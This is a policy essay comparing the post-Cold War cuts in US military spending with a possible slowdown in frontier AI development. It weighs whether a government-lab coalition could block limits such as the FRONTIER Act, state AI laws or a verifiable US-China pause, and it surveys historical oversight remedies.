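The simplest explanation of the 1990s is that the threat facing the United States determines how much it spends on its military, while contractors and legislators influence only what the money buys. The large fall in total spending and the survival of the V-22 both fit this explanation. But the level at which spending stopped falling could be evidence that the military-industrial complex had more power than this.

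| Fall after | Highest year | Lowest year | Fall | Years taken | Pentagon's share of GDP in lowest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War | 1952, $870 billion | 1955, $496 billion | 43% | 3 | 8.7% |
| Vietnam War | 1968, $742 billion | 1975, $505 billion | 32% | 7 | 5.3% |
| Cold War | 1985, $799 billion | 1998, $516 billion | 35% | 13 | 2.9% |

Sapolsky and Gholz called the post-Cold War cuts gentler than any others in the century. They were slower, but in percentage terms they were slightly deeper than the cuts after Vietnam. Adjusted for inflation, the cuts after Korea, Vietnam and the Cold War all stopped near $500 billion, in 1955, 1975 and 1998, even though the United States no longer faced the Soviet Union in 1998. The 1998 budget was 2% below that of 1961, the last one enacted under Eisenhower.

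In 1950, before it had a permanent arms industry, the United States had almost the same number of troops as in 1998, just under 1.5 million. But the 1998 military budget was twice as large, and spending on research and development was nearly nine times as high. The gap would probably be wider with an ordinary measure of inflation, because the Pentagon's method counts military pay rises as inflation, which makes old budgets look bigger.

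None of this proves that the military-industrial complex kept spending from falling further. By 1998 the United States had promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, and since 1993 the Pentagon had planned to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time. Planners might have wanted that ability even if they had no interest in protecting the army or the arms industry, so the budget figures can't be used to determine whether such interests kept spending up. The economy had also grown so much that the same sum was a far lighter burden, which may be why voters tolerated it.

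Military spending began to grow again in fiscal year 1999, before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The "new low plateau" that Perry had predicted, as quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had ended within six years. Even at the lowest point, Congress passed a defence appropriations bill $3.8 billion above the administration's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1998*. Growth was modest at first. In 2000 the Clinton administration still planned to keep military spending flat, after inflation, until 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*. The attacks and the wars that followed pushed the budget past its 1985 level by 2006. By 2026 Congress had approved $1 trillion for defence, and the Office of Management and Budget was requesting $1.5 trillion for 2027.

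External threats explain the size of the changes in US military spending better than the influence of the military-industrial complex does. Spending fell by a third as the rivalry with the Soviet Union ended and rose fastest after an attack, and the defense industry could not prevent the fall even when it was at its largest. Threats explain the level of spending much less well. At most, the evidence shows that the complex slowed the decline, determined some of what survived and perhaps raised the lowest point that spending reached by an amount nobody can measure.

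### A drawdown in AI

The Soviet collapse was easy to see, as troops went home from Eastern Europe and the state ceased to exist in December 1991. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be China dropping out of the race because of an economic crisis, a shortage of chips or an agreement that both governments could verify. All but the economic crisis would be much harder to see. A Chinese company could say it had stopped training larger models but continue in secret, so officials who wanted to keep racing could doubt the evidence for years. A long pause in technical progress would also weaken the case for a race, as would an accident that made both governments fear the technology more than each other. But American labs also compete with one another, so they could keep racing without a foreign rival.

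If the government only bought less AI, frontier labs would probably resist less than the arms makers did. Sapolsky and Gholz found that subcontractors with commercial customers adjusted to the 1990s cuts on their own, while the large contractors, which had no other market, lobbied to keep their production lines open. In this respect, a frontier lab is more like the subcontractors. Labs would probably put up more resistance to limits on training or selling models, because these would affect their business with private customers, who supply most of their revenue. By comparison, General Dynamics lost only one version of one missile under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

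The government's help to the labs would also be harder to wind down than a yearly weapons budget, because a data centre permit or a federal law overriding state AI rules would remain in force until somebody removed it.

The labs could also become less independent of the government. According to Mullins, the military's share of American aircraft production rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985, as airlines ordered less and the Pentagon ordered more. By 1985, 93% of work in American shipyards was for the military, after foreign yards had taken the commercial business. These industries came to depend on the Pentagon because they lost commercial customers, and they had few other buyers when the military budget fell. If private demand for AI collapsed while Washington was still spending heavily to stay ahead of China, a lab could become dependent in the same way.

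## How a state-lab coalition could turn policy away from restraint

Cold War arms control agreements left most of the arms makers' business intact, but several of the limits on AI under discussion in late 2026 would affect the labs' main business of training and selling ever more capable models. If a state-lab coalition has unwarranted influence, that influence should be visible in what happens to those limits.

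### The limits under discussion

No federal law stops a company from training or releasing a frontier model. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and it would bar states from imposing new requirements on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

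Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him.

State AI laws remain in force, but the administration has spent a year trying to weaken them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans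 and report incidents. The bill, sponsored by a Republican, then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The frontier lab xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, says the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The two lawsuits look like what one would expect from a state-lab coalition, although nobody has shown that xAI and the department coordinated them. The old law also dealt mainly with discrimination in automated decisions, not with the dangers of frontier models.

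The chief executives of the main labs say they want a slower pace but have not agreed on one. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It also barred its researchers from using any newly trained frontier model to improve later models during the new model's first 14 days. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as labs prove their safeguards.

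Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, supports a global pact to keep humans in control, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two in November before it paused general releases. A joint slowdown might be illegal, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be allowed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

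Outside evaluation depends mostly on the labs' consent. Under the Accord, the labs have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December. Amodei wants a law that would also place independent evaluators inside each lab, with access close to an employee's. The Commerce Department's testing centre is supposed to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

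Nothing the United States and China have announced from their talks limits what either country may train or release. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the US text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

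### The argument and its premises

The argument that a state-lab coalition would defeat such limits runs:

1. Frontier labs gain from rivalry with China.
2. Officials want American dominance in AI more than they want limits on it.
3. Secrecy and partnership weaken the people who are supposed to check the labs.
4. Opponents of the coalition are too weak to overcome it.
5. So costly limits will fail even when a disinterested judge would support them.

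### Whether the labs gain from rivalry

When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both as examples of companies using national security to argue against regulation. Both companies did ask for federal policy to override state AI laws. OpenAI also argued that the race with China was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not rely on fair use of copyrighted work. Anthropic's reply also cited China, but it asked for tighter chip controls and more government testing of models, so competition with China can be used to argue for adding rules as well as removing them.

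Abiri, a law professor, identifies three assumptions behind the idea that a country must deregulate to win: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that racing ahead makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three, and his main evidence against the first is how quickly Chinese models have caught up. But a short lead also supports his opponents' argument, because if the United States is six months ahead, a rule that delays its labs by six months would erase the lead. His case against the second assumption is stronger, because incident reports and short audits would take far less than six months.

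The companies' position has changed since those filings. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei now wants Congress to require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and to let the government block training or release. Arms makers in the Cold War did not ask Congress to let the government halt their production lines. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

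David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Some evidence supports him. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of its main lobbyists then publicly promised to change it, including the part on state laws. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor argues that a slowdown would also suit the labs financially, since each new model costs far more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching the AI debate (UA.News reports both views).

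It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but smaller research continued during the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that Anthropic encourages other companies to race to superintelligence by racing there itself to set an example of safety.

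Rivalry only partly serves a lab's interests. It can help the lab get a permit, a chip control or an exemption from a particular rule, but it can also force the lab to spend more and take risks that frighten its own staff. Labs would therefore tend to support limits that bind every competitor, including those in China, and resist limits that bind only them.

### What officials want

Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In August Sacks said of a proposal for government testing before release, "China's gonna win if we do this", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. These senior figures have said much the same thing for nearly two years.

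US officials also worry about losing control of the technology. In the same Shenzhen speech, Trump said of AI that "we have to be careful" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Bessent said in a speech that he wants the dialogue with China to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If officials feared only China, they would not offer it advice on testing.

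But the agreements so far have required the labs and agencies to give up almost nothing. The Pentagon had already said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, so the Shenzhen understanding barely constrains it. The Joint Chiefs similarly accepted the 1963 test ban once they knew that underground tests would continue. Even a disinterested official might refuse to limit American labs while Chinese ones continued, so the premise is hard to test until somebody offers officials a limit that would apply to both countries.

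### Oversight by partners

Close partnership can weaken oversight even if nobody intends it. The testing centre's contact with the White House is one risk, because the White House also promotes American AI abroad. Another risk comes from embedded evaluators, whom Amodei models on the supervisors who work inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia professor David Beim to study why its supervisors had missed the danger. He reported in 2009 that they deferred too much to the banks.

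A small number of partners is also easier to regulate. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would cover only the few companies that train the largest models. One agency with a hundred engineers could know each of them well, which would be impossible in an industry of thousands of companies. The government could also make contracts, permits and export licences conditional on safety, so on this reading a state-lab partnership gives it more ways to limit the labs than it would otherwise have.

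Officials can use the same powers for other purposes. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei does not ask in his essay who would keep the regulators honest. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic shows that the concern is real. A government that can block dangerous models could also block a safe one because its maker had refused a contract term, or allow a dangerous one because the Pentagon wanted it. Amodei's proposal that officials follow a defined procedure would help if courts enforced it quickly.

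### How strong the opponents are

The premise that the opponents are weak was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he plans to bring the bill back.

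The new majority in Congress may still spend its effort elsewhere. The AI measures closest to passing in late 2026 would restrict chip sales to China rather than limit American labs. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take power from their committees. Even if Congress passed a bill over Trump's veto, he could appoint people who would not enforce it.

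### If China offered a verifiable slowdown

Suppose Xi offered Trump a deal at their next meeting. For six months, neither country would train a model with more computing power than it used for its largest existing one, and inspectors from each would check chips and electricity use at the other's biggest data centres.

| Who | Gain from accepting | Loss from accepting | How they would act |
|---|---|---|---|
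| Trump | A historic deal that preserves the American lead | His promise that nothing will slow AI | He decides, perhaps without a treaty |
| Super Intelligence Force and Pentagon | Less danger of losing control of a model | Better military models, and part of their mission | Secret advice on whether China would cheat |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Time for safety work, lower training costs | New products, and the argument that China is about to catch up | Technical advice on inspection, testimony to Congress |
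| Google and xAI | The same relief from racing | A chance to overtake the leaders | Private lobbying, or training on until a law stops them |
| Nvidia | Almost nothing | Orders for new chips | Jensen Huang's access to Trump |
| Investors behind Leading the Future | Time for start-ups to catch up | Their case against regulation | Campaign money against legislators who support the deal |
| Worried lab employees | The pause that some have asked for | Some of the value of their shares | Leaks, open letters, resignations |
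| Democratic leaders | An answer to anxious voters | Exposure to the charge of trusting China | Hearings, and money for inspectors |

Much would depend on what officials assumed about cheating. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If both countries comply, it is still eight months ahead when the six-month deal ends. If China cheats from the first day and inspectors notice after two months, the lead falls to six months. If they never notice, it falls to two. An official who assumed a six-month lead and undetected cheating could tell the president that the deal would erase the lead. Each assumption could be defended separately, as could those behind the estimates of Soviet missiles.

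Few people outside the government and the labs could contradict that official. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 missile treaty. The banned SS-20 looked identical to the permitted SS-25 from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. No comparable physical measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. Inspectors could count chips, but they would have trouble telling a forbidden training run from the ordinary work of serving customers. The people best able to design such a test work at the labs.

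Nobody on the losing side would have to oppose the deal in public. The Pentagon could ask for another study of cheating, Nvidia could warn the president privately about lost sales, and a lab could say it supported the principle but doubted the inspections. The offer could lapse while these objections were under review.

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably decide the matter. If they said the inspections were good enough, officials would find it hard to argue that a slowdown would cripple American AI. Both have publicly asked for shared limits, and their own staff would hold them to that position. If they found fault with every inspection method, even those that independent engineers considered adequate, this would be better evidence of a coalition against restraint than any contract or campaign donation so far.

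### A coalition as the means of restraint

An alliance between government and labs might instead be the only way to enforce a limit on AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of nearly all the material that could be used to make a bomb. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. The American president could make that promise because no private company had nuclear weapons to sell. A president could not promise Xi Jinping that OpenAI would stop training AI models unless he had the power to stop it. A voluntary slowdown by the labs may also need government approval to be legal.

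State control of fissile material made nuclear restraint possible, but for a long time it produced little. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to about 31,000 in 1967, while the government had complete control of the material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also mainly restricted countries that did not yet have the bomb. A state-lab coalition might likewise support limits on China, open models and small companies while its own members continued developing AI. Fujimoto and Benz add that companies lead the development of AI and that its methods change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

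The government can also have power over the labs without merging with them. From 1954, Congress let private companies run nuclear power plants under federal licences, and a regulator could close an unsafe plant without owning it. Amodei's proposal to let an agency block training follows the same principle. If licensing works, the atomic precedent is a better argument for a strong regulator than for a coalition.

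### Remedies with a record

In 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman to investigate waste in military production. It started with $15,000, visited factories and usually reported unanimously. At a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio, it found that inspectors were approving defective aircraft engines. It succeeded partly because it supported the war and questioned only how companies carried out their contracts. But it stayed out of the most secret work. In June 1943 the secretary of war asked Truman to drop his questions about a huge plant in Washington state, which would make plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman agreed. A similar committee on AI could expose wasteful contracts and false safety claims, but it would need staff with security clearances and access to unreleased models.

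Independent estimates help only if they reach the people who decide. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence office doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the secret estimate recorded its dissent. The public version mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the purpose of certain metal tubes. An estimate of China's progress in AI would need a rule that the public version include any agency's dissent.

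The United States had a dedicated arms control agency from 1961 to 1999. It gave people inside government a professional reason to want agreements, and its director could advise the president directly. It helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but presidents could weaken it easily. After the 1972 arms agreements, Nixon cut its budget and replaced many of its senior staff under pressure from Senator Henry Jackson, and Reagan appointed people who opposed the treaties it had worked on. In 1997, while seeking Republican votes for a chemical weapons treaty, the Clinton administration agreed to merge it into the State Department. An AI equivalent would probably last longer if the president could not easily dismiss its head.

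Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had more success in contradicting the Pentagon. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary. The paper found that a near-perfect missile shield was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon demanded its withdrawal, but outside reviewers supported the paper, and the office kept it in print. The Republican majority elected in 1994 stopped funding the office the next year, saving about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so legislators could reopen it by funding it again. It would be well suited to assessing AI, because it worked for both parties and was independent of the executive and industry.

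Disclosure rules work best when somebody has to act on the information. A 1982 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a weapon's cost rises far above its estimate. In the worst cases, the Pentagon must cancel the weapon unless the defence secretary certifies that the country needs it. In 2024 the expected cost of the new Sentinel nuclear missile rose by 81%, to about $141 billion, and the Pentagon certified the missile and continued the programme. The public learned the price, but the weapon's buyer still decided whether to go ahead. A law could make labs report serious incidents and stop the training involved until somebody certified that it was safe to continue. It would have the same weakness if the certifier were the Pentagon or the Super Intelligence Force.
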